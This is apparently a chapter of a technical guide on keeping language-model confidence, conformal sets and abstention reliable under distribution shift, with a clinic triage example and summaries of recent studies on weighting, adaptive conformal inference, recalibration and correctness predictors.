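### How much coverage a conformal set can lose

For conformal sets, there is a limit on the damage. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event:

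d = max over events A of |P_old(A) − P_new(A)|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let P_old and P_new be the distributions of the true answer's nonconformity score before and after the shift. If the calibration cases and the new case are independent, then

coverage after the shift ≥ 1 − α − d.

The proof takes three steps:

1. A set contains the true answer when that answer's score is at most q, the cut-off from the calibration set.
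2. For a new case from the old distribution, this happens with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets.
3. For any fixed q, "the score is at most q" is an event, so moving to the new distribution can lower its probability by at most d.

The clinic's cut-off in the earlier example was 0.88. The table shows how the scores of the true causes might be distributed on the calibration set and after two shifts, assuming the distribution within each band stays the same.

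| Score of the true cause | Calibration set | After shift 1 | After shift 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.50 | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.50 to 0.88 | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| Above 0.88 | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Distance d from the calibration set | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Coverage | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Shift 1 causes the largest loss of coverage that the bound allows. Shift 2 is larger but doesn't reduce coverage, because no scores cross the cut-off. A shift that lowers the scores would raise coverage. The bound therefore limits how far coverage can fall but doesn't determine how it will change. In the worst case, the bound offers no protection. Doula and Mühlhäuser show this with an example in which every calibration score is 0 and every new score is 1, so the cut-off is 0 and coverage falls to zero.

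The same reasoning applies to abstention. Suppose a system answers 45% of messages correctly and 5% incorrectly, and withholds answers to the rest, for a selective risk of 10%. A shift with a distance of 0.1 could turn 10 percentage points of right answers into wrong ones, raising the selective risk to 15/50, or 30%. A small shift can hurt selective risk more than coverage because selective risk is calculated over only the released answers.

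To estimate d, the builder needs the true answers for some new cases. If only the inputs have changed, the distance between the old and new inputs is an upper bound on d. But for images or text, that distance is hard to estimate and often close to 1, which makes the bound useless.

Comparing inputs can also miss a change in the relation between inputs and answers. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) fitted a model that converts an air-quality sensor's readings into carbon monoxide levels. They used data from before December and tested the model on the winter that followed. For any single input variable, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, but the cold and the ageing of the sensor changed the carbon monoxide level that a given reading indicated.

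Their full test covered 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. On test data from the same conditions as the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset. Under conditions with little or no precedent in training, such as higher ship speeds or a new type of engine fault, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval. The researchers found no systematic difference in how these methods ranked under this severe shift.

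### Changing only how the model runs

Doula and Mühlhäuser measured how much coverage conformal sets lose when only the serving configuration changes. They used 12 configurations, combining three numerical precisions (16-bit, 8-bit and the 4-bit format nf4) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. For each of eight small language models, they calibrated the sets under one configuration and tested them under another.

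The clinic's example shows how lowering the model's temperature can reduce coverage. Suppose the wrapper was fitted at a temperature of 1 and puts every cause with a probability of at least 0.12 in its prediction set. For one message, the model gives influenza 0.70, a cold 0.20, an allergy 0.06 and something else 0.04, so the set contains influenza and a cold. If an engineer lowers the temperature to 0.5, the first two probabilities become 0.92 and 0.07, and the set contains only influenza. If the patient has a cold, the set no longer includes the right answer.

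The table shows average coverage over the eight models when they ran in the 4-bit format at a temperature of 0.5, with a target of 0.90. "Matched" means calibration used the same configuration. The next column averages over the 11 other calibration configurations, and the last uses the worst of those 11 for each model.

| Questions | Matched | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
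| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 topics) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

On MMLU-Pro, every model's coverage fell far below the target, with the lowest at 0.443. Out of at most ten options, matched sets contained 7.1 on average and mismatched sets only 4.0. A team that monitored set size but not coverage could easily mistake the failure for an improvement, because smaller sets appear more informative.

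On MobileActions the effect was mild, and for some models it was reversed. On DBPedia-14, the average mismatched coverage of Qwen2.5 7B was 0.946, above the target. But when the same model ran at other temperatures, its coverage fell to 0.567, averaged over all four running temperatures. The sets contained 0.58 topics on average, so at least 42% of them were empty. High temperatures spread the probability over the 14 topics, which can leave even the most likely topic below the cut-off.

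Temperature and precision are hard to separate in these averages. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the running temperature at 0.5 and averaged over the three precisions, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro was 0.648, almost the same as before. The problem is therefore not specific to the 4-bit format, but we can't tell from this average how much harm a change of precision does on its own, because the calibration configurations also varied in temperature.

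Another score, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely answer down and applies a small penalty for large sets, reduced the loss of coverage but did not remove it. Its average mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro was 0.876, with 7.2 options per set. When the researchers calibrated under all 12 configurations and used the most cautious cut-off, coverage on MMLU-Pro was 0.919, with 7.5 options per set. If engineers may change the configuration without notice, a builder can choose between larger sets and an unreliable guarantee.

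### Claim filters calibrated on another model's answers

Filters that remove doubtful claims from long answers depend on the same assumption. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. They gave the language model a reference text and filtered the model's claims using Mohri and Hashimoto's procedure.

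One test compared two calibration sets. The first contained 50 examples that GPT-4 wrote and Mohri and Hashimoto labeled. The second came from the tested model's own answers to 50 questions. When Qwen3 4B was tested with the GPT-4 calibration set, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on mathematics.

Small shortfalls in this test could be due to chance, because with 50 calibration examples and a 90% target, the long-run rate has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points even without a shift. The large drop on mathematics is better evidence that the shift had an effect. Some scores from small entailment models, which judge whether the reference text supports a claim, seemed to withstand the change, but they did so by deleting many true claims. Different scores held up when Chen and colleagues replaced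 Qwen with a Llama or SmolLM2 model.

They then made the test answers themselves less reliable by replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones written by another language model. The share of fully true answers fell sharply as the replacements increased. This is a severe test, because replacing a tenth of the claims puts a false one into every ten-claim answer.

Adding false claims to the calibration set as well helped only when there were enough of them. When 25% of the claims in the test answers were false, a calibration set with 10% false claims left the filter far below its target, while one with 25% restored it to the target. But the threshold became so strict that many more answers were left empty, because the scores could not separate false claims from true ones and the filter met its target by deleting both.

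Empty answers can make such a filter look better than it is, because the usual measure counts an answer with no claims as fully true. Suppose a filter empties 40 of 100 answers, and 45 of the other 60 are fully true. The usual measure gives 85%, but only 75% of the nonempty answers are fully true. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the share of answers that still contain a claim and the share of those that are fully true.

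### A test protocol

A builder can run most of these tests before launch. The table lists shifts that the clinic could simulate.

| What changes | How the clinic could test it |
|---|---|
| Time | Fit the wrapper on older messages and test it on the most recent months |
| Patients, with some overlap | Put more older patients in the test set than in the calibration set |
| Patients, with no overlap | Fit on patients under 65 and test on those over 65 |
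| Quality of the input | Misspell or delete a growing share of the words |
| Frequency of the answers | Resample the messages so that influenza rises from 10% to 40% |
| Meaning of the labels | Relabel some messages under a different fever cut-off |
| Serving configuration | Calibrate and test under every pair of precisions and temperatures that engineers might use |
| Model version | Calibrate on the old version's answers and test on the new one's |

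To create a shift with some overlap, Lawal and colleagues split the data on a single variable, such as age. They standardise the variable to z and assign each case to the fitting data with probability σ(−1.5z). A patient one standard deviation older than average has an 18% chance of going into the fitting data, while one who is one standard deviation younger has an 82% chance. Both sets include patients of all ages, but those in the test set are older on average.

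The steps are the same for every shift:

1. Divide the data by the unit that will be new in use. All of one patient's messages should go on the same side. Lawal and colleagues kept each engine's records together for this reason.
2. Fit the wrapper on the unshifted data, then fix the temperature, threshold and cut-off.
3. Test on unshifted cases first, to check that the wrapper works as intended.
4. Apply each shift at several strengths without refitting anything.
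5. Repeat the test with several calibration sets, to separate the effect of the shift from chance.

Choosing between wrappers using only unshifted data is risky. Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on unshifted data. The improvements from tuning predicted improvements under the original conditions and mild shift, but not under severe shift, where the correlation was 0.04.

The clinic may need fewer labels than the number of tests suggests. Estimating 90% coverage to within about 3 percentage points takes around 400 labelled cases. Misspelling words or changing the serving configuration doesn't change the true cause, so the clinic can use the same 400 messages for all those tests. Testing for a real change in what the labels mean requires new labels.

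Average ECE is not enough to judge the results, because overconfidence about one group of patients can cancel underconfidence about another. The builder should report several other measures for each shift at each strength.

| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, and average confidence minus accuracy | Whether the model became less accurate, and whether it is overconfident or underconfident |
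| AUROC | Whether the signal still ranks right answers above wrong ones |
| Answer rate, selective risk and total cost at the fixed threshold | What the change would cost in use |
| Coverage, average set size and share of empty sets | Whether the sets became smaller by leaving out true answers |
| Share of answers left with any content, and accuracy among them | Whether a filter meets its target by deleting everything |
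| The worst group and the worst configuration | Failures that an average hides |

Coverage for the worst group can be well below the average. In Lawal and colleagues' tests, it was 5 to 10 percentage points lower even under mild shift.

Tests of numerical predictions need to measure interval width as well as coverage, since a method can reach full coverage with intervals too wide to use. In some of Lawal and colleagues' tests, Gaussian processes reached full coverage with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of true values. Lawal and colleagues rank methods by the Winkler score, where lower is better. The score is the width of the interval plus, if the true value lies outside it, 2/α times the distance to the nearer end. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40, so an interval 10 units wide that misses by 2 units scores 90, while an interval 30 units wide that contains the true value scores 30.

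The clinic should also decide before the test what result would make it switch the wrapper off. The clinic's costs suggest a limit of 10% on selective risk.

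## Repairing a wrapper after conditions change

A clinic that has switched off a failing wrapper will usually have many new messages but few confirmed diagnoses to repair it with. Afrin and Shihab compare two possible worlds to prove that the new messages alone cannot guarantee a repair. In both, every new message looks the same and gets the same score. The model's answer is right with probability 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other. A procedure given only the old labelled data and the new unlabelled messages receives the same information in both worlds, so it must report the same confidence q. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| in one world and |q − 3/4| in the other. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4. The clinic could face this problem if a new virus caused the same symptoms as influenza.

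Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use unlabelled inputs to bound the loss of coverage. A classifier scores every possible answer, so the true answer's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. They choose weights for the old examples that make the resulting bound as small as possible, but it can still be very loose. For the message with probabilities 0.93, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, the nonconformity scores run from 0.07 to 0.99. If every new message were like this one and the cut-off were 0.88, coverage could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

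A guarantee therefore requires new labels or an assumption that links the old data to the new.

| What the builder has | Repair | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled new inputs | Importance weighting | The input-label relation is unchanged, and the old inputs cover the new ones |
| Unlabelled new inputs | Abstaining where plausible models disagree | One rule from a known class fits both old and new cases |
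| The true answer after each prediction | Adaptive conformal inference | Nothing, for long-run coverage |
| A small labelled sample | Refitting | The sample is representative of the new conditions |

### Importance weighting

Suppose patients over 65 sent 20% of the calibration messages and now send 50%, but any given message still has the same likely causes. The clinic can weight each calibration message from an older patient by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each one from a younger patient by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Suppose also that a score of 0.9 is equally common in both groups, and that answers with this score are right 95% of the time for younger patients and 70% for older ones. With the old mix of patients, these answers were right 90% of the time. The weighted accuracy is 82.5%, which is what the clinic should now expect.

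In general, the weight is w(x) = P_new(x)/P_old(x). For any loss ℓ,

E_new[ℓ(X, Y)] = Σₓ P_new(x) Σ_y P(y | x) ℓ(x, y)

= Σₓ P_old(x) w(x) Σ_y P(y | x) ℓ(x, y)

= E_old[w(X) ℓ(X, Y)].

The derivation assumes covariate shift, meaning that P(y | x) is the same for old and new data. It also requires that every kind of input occurring now had some chance of occurring before. If no patient over 65 had ever written in, no weighting of the old messages could make up for the missing ones. When both conditions hold, the builder can fit a temperature by minimising the weighted log loss, or choose the abstention threshold with the lowest weighted cost.

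Weighting makes estimates less precise, because a few examples can dominate. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For 1,000 calibration messages, 200 of them from older patients, the effective sample size (n_eff) is 640. If only 20 were from older patients, it would be 78.

### Weighted conformal sets

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, applied these weights to answer sets. Ordinary split conformal prediction treats the n calibration examples and the new one alike, giving each a share of 1/(n + 1). The weighted version gives calibration example i a share of

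pᵢ(x) = w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)),

and assigns the new example's share, w(x) divided by the same total, to a score of infinity. The cut-off is the lowest score at which the shares, added up from the smallest score, reach 1 − α.

This works because each example's weight measures how much more common such inputs have become. Under covariate shift, if we know all n + 1 examples but not which one is new, each example's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight. The new score therefore falls at or below the weighted cut-off with probability at least 1 − α.

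Suppose 80 of the clinic's 99 calibration messages came from younger patients and 19 from older ones, and an older patient sends a new message. The total weight is 80 × 0.625 + 19 × 2.5 + 2.5 = 100, so each younger patient's message has a 0.625% share and each older patient's has 2.5%. At most 10% of the weight may lie above the cut-off. If the three highest calibration scores all belong to older patients, they and the new message's infinite score account for the full 10%, so the cut-off is the fourth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest. If that score is 0.95, the sets contain every cause with a probability of at least 0.05, instead of at least 0.12. A new message with a weight above 10.8 would get all four causes, because its own share would exceed 10%.

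In practice, the builder has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and weight each input by p̂/(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the classifier's estimated probability that the input is new. Any constant factor cancels when the weights are normalized into shares.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise with five input variables. They artificially changed the mix of test inputs and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% coverage target. Ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, while weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage with weighting varied more between trials than ordinary coverage had without a shift. Ordinary coverage varied by about the same amount when the researchers used only n_eff calibration examples, so the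 smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

The test favoured logistic regression, one of the two classifiers, because it had exactly the right form for this artificial shift. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which made the weight infinite, so the researchers capped its probabilities. It also produced some much longer intervals.

Estimating weights is easier if the builder knows what has changed. If only the age mix is different, and messages from each age group look the same as before, the weights depend on age alone. The clinic can then estimate them by comparing each age group's old and new proportions, without modeling the text.

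Like the ordinary guarantee, the weighted one holds on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes how to get a guarantee for one particular calibration set by computing the weighted quantile at a stricter level. It also warns about bounds that depend on the largest weight. In its example, the weight is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere, and under such a bound the calibration set counts as if it were 21 times smaller. By the formula for n_eff, its effective size would shrink by less than a quarter.

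If the frequencies of the correct answers have changed instead, the weights depend on the correct answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits this version to Podkopaev and Ramdas. When influenza rises from 10% to 40% of cases, old influenza messages get a weight of 4 and other old messages get 0.67. The clinic can estimate the new frequency without labeling new messages if each illness still presents the same way. Suppose the model answers "influenza" for 80% of influenza messages and 5% of others, and now gives that answer for 35% of all messages. The new share of influenza messages, f, then satisfies 0.80f + 0.05(1 − f) = 0.35, so f is 40%.

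### Weights for language-model prompts

Comparing old and new prompts directly is impractical because text can vary in too many ways. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) use a separate model to turn each prompt into a vector of 384 numbers that reflects its meaning, then train the classifier on these vectors. A new prompt's weight can still be so large that its set contains every answer, so their method, DS-CP, replaces that weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. This also lets DS-CP use one cut-off for a whole batch of new prompts.

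The replacement no longer guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α. The guaranteed level is lower by a term that reflects how much the scores of true answers differ between old and new prompts, which the builder can't measure without labels. The share assigned to infinity lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1). For a 90% target, the sets must therefore contain every answer if n_eff is below 9, and this share alone cannot force them to if n_eff is above 81.

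Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on 16 open models, using multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs for every model, and on more than half the pairs for several models. DS-CP raised the median coverage of every model but made the prediction sets moderately larger.

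The method helped most where ordinary prediction sets had the lowest coverage, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that it adapts to the shift. But enlarging every set could produce the same pattern, because low coverage leaves more room for improvement. Comparing the method with ordinary sets built for a higher target, such as 95%, would be a better test.

### Adaptive conformal inference

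If the clinic learns the true cause of each message after making a prediction, it can keep adjusting the wrapper. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the miss rate that sets the cut-off. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the rate used for message t. Let errₜ be 1 if the set for message t misses the true cause and 0 if it contains it. Then

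αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a small step size. A miss lowers αₜ and makes the next set larger, while a hit makes it slightly smaller.

The table shows three steps for the clinic's 99 calibration scores, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05.

| Message | αₜ | Rank of the cut-off | Result | Next αₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90 | miss | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 95 | miss | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 99 | hit | 0.015 |

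A miss lowers αₜ by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so one miss balances nine hits. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T messages gives

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This bound holds for any sequence of data, however conditions change. With the γ of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used and a starting value of 0.1, the bound is 181/T, which falls to 1 percentage point after 18,100 messages. A γ of 0.05 would reduce the number of messages needed to 1,900, but the sets would vary more in size.

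The guarantee is weak for any single period. A wrapper that returned all four causes nine times and then an empty set would satisfy it. The method can also react slowly. Suppose a shift raises the miss rate from 10% to 25%. With a γ of 0.005, αₜ would at first fall by an average of 0.00075 per message, so moving it from 0.1 to 0.02 would take more than 100 messages. Larger sets in a later, easier period could bring the average back to 90%, but this wouldn't help the patients whose sets had missed the true cause.

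Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility and on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election, with a 90% coverage target. They examined 12 stocks and showed detailed results for four on which a fixed α clearly failed. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed version failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's coverage over two-year windows stayed near 90%. In the election test, they ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone to imitate the order of reporting. When the time zone changed, coverage dropped sharply for the fixed version but not for the adaptive one.

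On the stock data, dividing each error by the predicted volatility gave scores that stayed fairly stable over time. Without this step, the adaptive method's coverage swung much further from the target.

Gibbs and Candès assume that each true answer arrives before the next prediction and leave delayed or batched answers as an open problem. If diagnoses took a week, a sudden shift would affect a week of messages before αₜ began to respond. If only patients who stayed ill came back for a diagnosis, αₜ would reflect only the errors on those patients.

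Later work has improved the method's short-term behaviour. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds short-term coverage without the builder having to know the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the sets use past data so that they respond to shifts sooner. It keeps the same update for αₜ, so the long-run guarantee still holds.

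### Refitting on a few new labels

A builder can refit the wrapper using a small labelled sample from the new conditions. Afrin and Shihab tested this on language-model judges, which score other models' answers. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, then stated the probability that the candidate was correct. They used 40 questions from each of eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and summarisation.

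A transfer means fitting a wrapper on one task and using it on another. The main test had 448 transfers across eight judges and eight tasks. Four larger judges added 224, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56, and repeating the main test on answers from a second model added 448, for a total of 1,176.

The researchers first asked whether the difference in accuracy between two tasks could predict a failed transfer. This difference is somewhat related to calibration, because calibration error is at least the gap between accuracy and average confidence. If accuracy falls from 80% to 50% while average confidence stays at 80%, calibration error is at least 30 percentage points.

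A wrapper transferred to a new task can fail even when accuracy doesn't change. Suppose half the answers score 0.25 and half 0.75, and these scores match how often the answers are right on the old task. On the new task, the answers at 0.25 are right 75% of the time and those at 0.75 only 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but the calibration error on the new one is 0.5.

In the main test, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. On the second model's answers, it was 0.09. Measuring the gap and the outcome on overlapping labels would have raised the main test's correlation to 0.44. Measuring the gap also requires labels from the new task, which a builder could use to refit the wrapper instead.

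The table shows the results of using 16 such labels in the 448 main transfers. A transfer counts as harmful if the wrapper has a worse Brier score on the new task than the judge's original scores do.

| Wrapper | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | all tasks except the new one | −0.163 | 17% |
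| Temperature scaling | 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | one old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

New labels reduced the share of harmful transfers from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling and from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling. Afrin and Shihab highlight the contrast between 9% and 34%, but this compares temperature scaling with new labels to Platt scaling without them, so both the method and the data differ. Each test used only 24 answers, so any one transfer's result is noisy. The transfers also reuse the same judges and tasks, and the 95% intervals are wide (0% to 24% for the 9% figure and 18% to 48% for the 34% figure).

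The judges' original scores were also very poor, with an average Brier score of 0.414. The best repair lowered this to 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. Much of the benefit probably came from moderating extreme scores.

An old wrapper did more damage when the judge's original scores were better. For the four larger judges, Platt scaling fitted on an old task was harmful in 55% of transfers, while refitting it on new labels improved the Brier score by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the old Platt scaling worsened the Brier score by 0.052, while refitting improved it by 0.052 with no harmful transfers.

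Importance weighting left the average Brier score in the main transfers unchanged at 0.362, even though the effective sample size (n_eff) was 23.9 out of 24. A classifier could tell the text of the two tasks apart almost perfectly, so the old questions hardly overlapped with the new ones, and capping the weights left them nearly equal. A high n_eff can therefore be misleading, and a builder should also check how easily the classifier separates old inputs from new. In an artificial shift with good overlap, the same code lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, almost exactly what the true weights achieved. A correction for label shift also worked on artificial data but was harmful in 49% of the main transfers.

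Afrin and Shihab built a statistical test that can prove a transferred wrapper has failed but can never prove that one works. In simulations, it detected none of the failures with up to 256 labels per task and only 13% with 1,024, so a small sample is better used to refit the wrapper.

### Certified abstention under new conditions

A builder can also recertify an abstention threshold for each new set of conditions. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models that choose from a list of options, such as possible topics for a customer's question. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, then kept them fixed during the abstention tests.

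Their system predicts errors from signals such as top probability, margin and the number of options. It uses *Learn then Test* to certify a threshold for each known type of input. Unfamiliar inputs get the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on the original data and one on two practice tasks that imitate a shift. No guarantee applies to a new kind of shift, so the researchers counted how often selective risk exceeded a 10% target in 27 tests per model (nine shifted test sets for each of three training runs).

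| Rule for answering | Misses of the target, 0.6B | Answer rate and risk, 0.6B | Misses of the target, 4B | Answer rate and risk, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set has one member | 14 | 54%, 24.5% | 9 | 74%, 12.1% |
| Top probability, certified threshold | 15 | 43%, 16.0% | 5 | 56%, 7.7% |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 | 38%, 6.4% | 3 | 56%, 4.8% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 | 33%, 5.2% | 6 | 60%, 6.2% |
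| Full system's score, stricter threshold for all inputs | 3 | 33%, 5.8% | 2 | 53%, 3.8% |

The learned score helped more than assigning inputs to different thresholds. The rule in the last row had the fewest misses, but Saeed and colleagues found it after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. At a 5% target, the full system never exceeded the limit, but only because it answered almost nothing.

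The benefit also depended on fine-tuning. On the original Qwen models, the full system couldn't certify any threshold at a 10% target. With a certified threshold on top probability, the smaller model answered 24% of shifted inputs and missed the target on seven of the nine test sets. The larger model answered 53% and met the target on all nine.

The researchers also tested alarms to signal when to recertify. When only the frequencies of the answers changed, alarms based on confidence or on distance from earlier inputs went off in at most 1% of cases. An alarm that compared how often the model predicted each answer with its earlier rate detected 95% to 99% of large shifts, after about 36 inputs, but it also went off in 6% to 10% of runs without any shift. Switching to the stricter threshold after an alarm reduced failures but didn't end them. On MMLU exam questions, the share of runs above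 the 10% limit fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger.

When labelled data arrive, SHIFT-JEV can also train a small set of added weights, which produces a different predictor. It keeps an update only if accuracy on new cases improves significantly and accuracy on earlier ones falls by no more than 5 percentage points. After four rounds on the smaller model, SHIFT-JEV reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five other training methods. On the larger model, it ended 0.4 to 1.4 points behind those methods because it rejected some modest improvements that 80 examples were too few to confirm.

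Recertifying the smaller updated model on 160 labelled cases per task had mixed results. On customer requests, some of which matched none of the options, the model went from answering none to answering 44.5%, with a selective risk of 4.5%. On the original tasks, risk was 11.6%, above the target. On financial news, the model answered 1.2% of inputs and got 40% of those wrong.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

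When the new inputs don't overlap with the old ones, importance weighting is impossible, but a system can still abstain on unfamiliar inputs. Distance from the training data may be a poor guide to when it should abstain. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, a risk score based only on distance had an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and some familiar-looking exam questions got confident wrong answers.

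A more principled rule is to abstain when explanations that fit the old data equally well give different answers for a new case. Suppose every calibration message that mentioned a fever also mentioned a cough, and all of those patients had influenza. "Fever means influenza" and "a cough means influenza" then fit the old data equally well. If a new patient has a fever but no cough, the two rules give different answers, and more messages of the old kind could never show which is right, so the wrapper should abstain.

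*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) traces the theory of this approach to work by Goldwasser and colleagues in 2020. The learner has labelled cases from the old conditions and unlabelled ones from the new. It must rarely abstain under the old conditions (completeness) and make few errors on the new cases it answers (soundness). Completeness is needed because a learner that always abstained would be sound but useless.

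Goel and colleagues extend the theory to systems that act in steps, such as a self-driving car that learns from an expert driver. Their algorithm works as follows when each policy, or rule for choosing actions, always picks the same action in a given situation:

1. Keep every policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions in the old environment, and choose one of them to follow.
2. Use unlabelled recordings from the new environment to choose a small group of the other policies as validators.
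3. Follow the chosen policy for as long as every validator would take the same action.
4. Stop at the first disagreement.

The new environment can differ from the old one in any way, but the expert must follow the same policy in both, and that policy must be among the candidates. The guarantee limits both the chance of stopping in the old environment and the extra cost before stopping in the new one. For m labelled and m unlabelled recordings, a failure probability of 5% and N candidate policies, both are at most

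6 √(42 ln N / m),

with the extra cost measured as a fraction of the largest possible cost. For 1,000 candidates, bringing this down to 10% would take about a million recordings of each kind. The formula is a worst-case bound, so a real system might need far fewer.

A builder with a frozen predictor could train several small models on the old labelled data and abstain when they disagree with the predictor. This would not help if, for example, a clinic changed its fever cut-off for influenza, because the models and the predictor could all agree on an answer that was no longer correct.

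## Whether a model knows more about its errors than an outside observer

The clinic could check its model's answers by training a probe on the model's hidden states, or by training another company's model to spot errors from the text of each message and answer. If the hidden states carry information about correctness that the other model can't get from the text, a purely external wrapper will miss it. Otherwise, the clinic needs no access to its model's internals and can use whichever observer spots errors best.

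Anyone with a copy of the model could recompute its hidden states from the message and the answer. The practical question is whether a model with different weights can predict the first model's errors equally well. Researchers use the term "privileged knowledge" for anything the second model would miss.

### Two models that predict each other's errors

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, had two language models predict their own correctness and each other's:

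1. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each wrote answers to MMLU exam questions, and a language model with access to the correct answers marked them.
2. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 marked answers, separately for its own answers and the other model's, to reply "yes" or "no" when asked about correctness.
3. On about 3,500 other questions, they used the probability of "yes" as the confidence.

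In one version, the predictor saw only the question and predicted whether the named model would get it right. In the other, it also saw the answer.

| Model that answered | Model that predicted | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with answer | AUROC, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
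| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

The paper highlights the accuracies in the first two rows, 77.6% and 78.2%, which suggest that Llama has no advantage in predicting itself. But Llama got about 78% of MMLU questions right, so predicting "right" every time would have been about as accurate as either model. AUROC, which is more informative here, also shows no advantage for Llama but a small one for Qwen (0.763 against 0.732).

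When the predictors saw the answer as well, Qwen was better at predicting both models' correctness. Qwen got 83.5% of MMLU questions right, and Xiao and colleagues attribute its advantage to this greater knowledge. A model that can work out the correct answer can check another model's answer against it. The same pattern appeared without fine-tuning among five smaller models, where Qwen3 8B was the best predictor of every model's correctness. Its AUROC for Mistral 7B was 0.844, compared with 0.633 when Mistral predicted its own correctness.

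### Learning from many models' records

An outside observer can also learn from the records of several models at once. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on marked answers from eight models, with the name of the answering model in the prompt, and called the result a generalised correctness model. For comparison, they trained eight separate predictors, each on one model's answers. On MMLU, the average AUROC was 0.866 for the generalised model and 0.825 for the separate predictors.

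The general predictor had eight times as many examples as each separate one, so some of its advantage could come from longer training. When the researchers trained both kinds until more training stopped helping, the difference for Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018. The general predictor also worked on Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data. Its AUROC there was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers.

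For Llama 3.1 8B, the general predictor's AUROC was 0.781 when given only the question, 0.852 when also given the chosen option, and 0.890 when given the full answer. It therefore gained from the question's difficulty, the plausibility of the chosen option and the answer's wording, all of which an outside observer can see.

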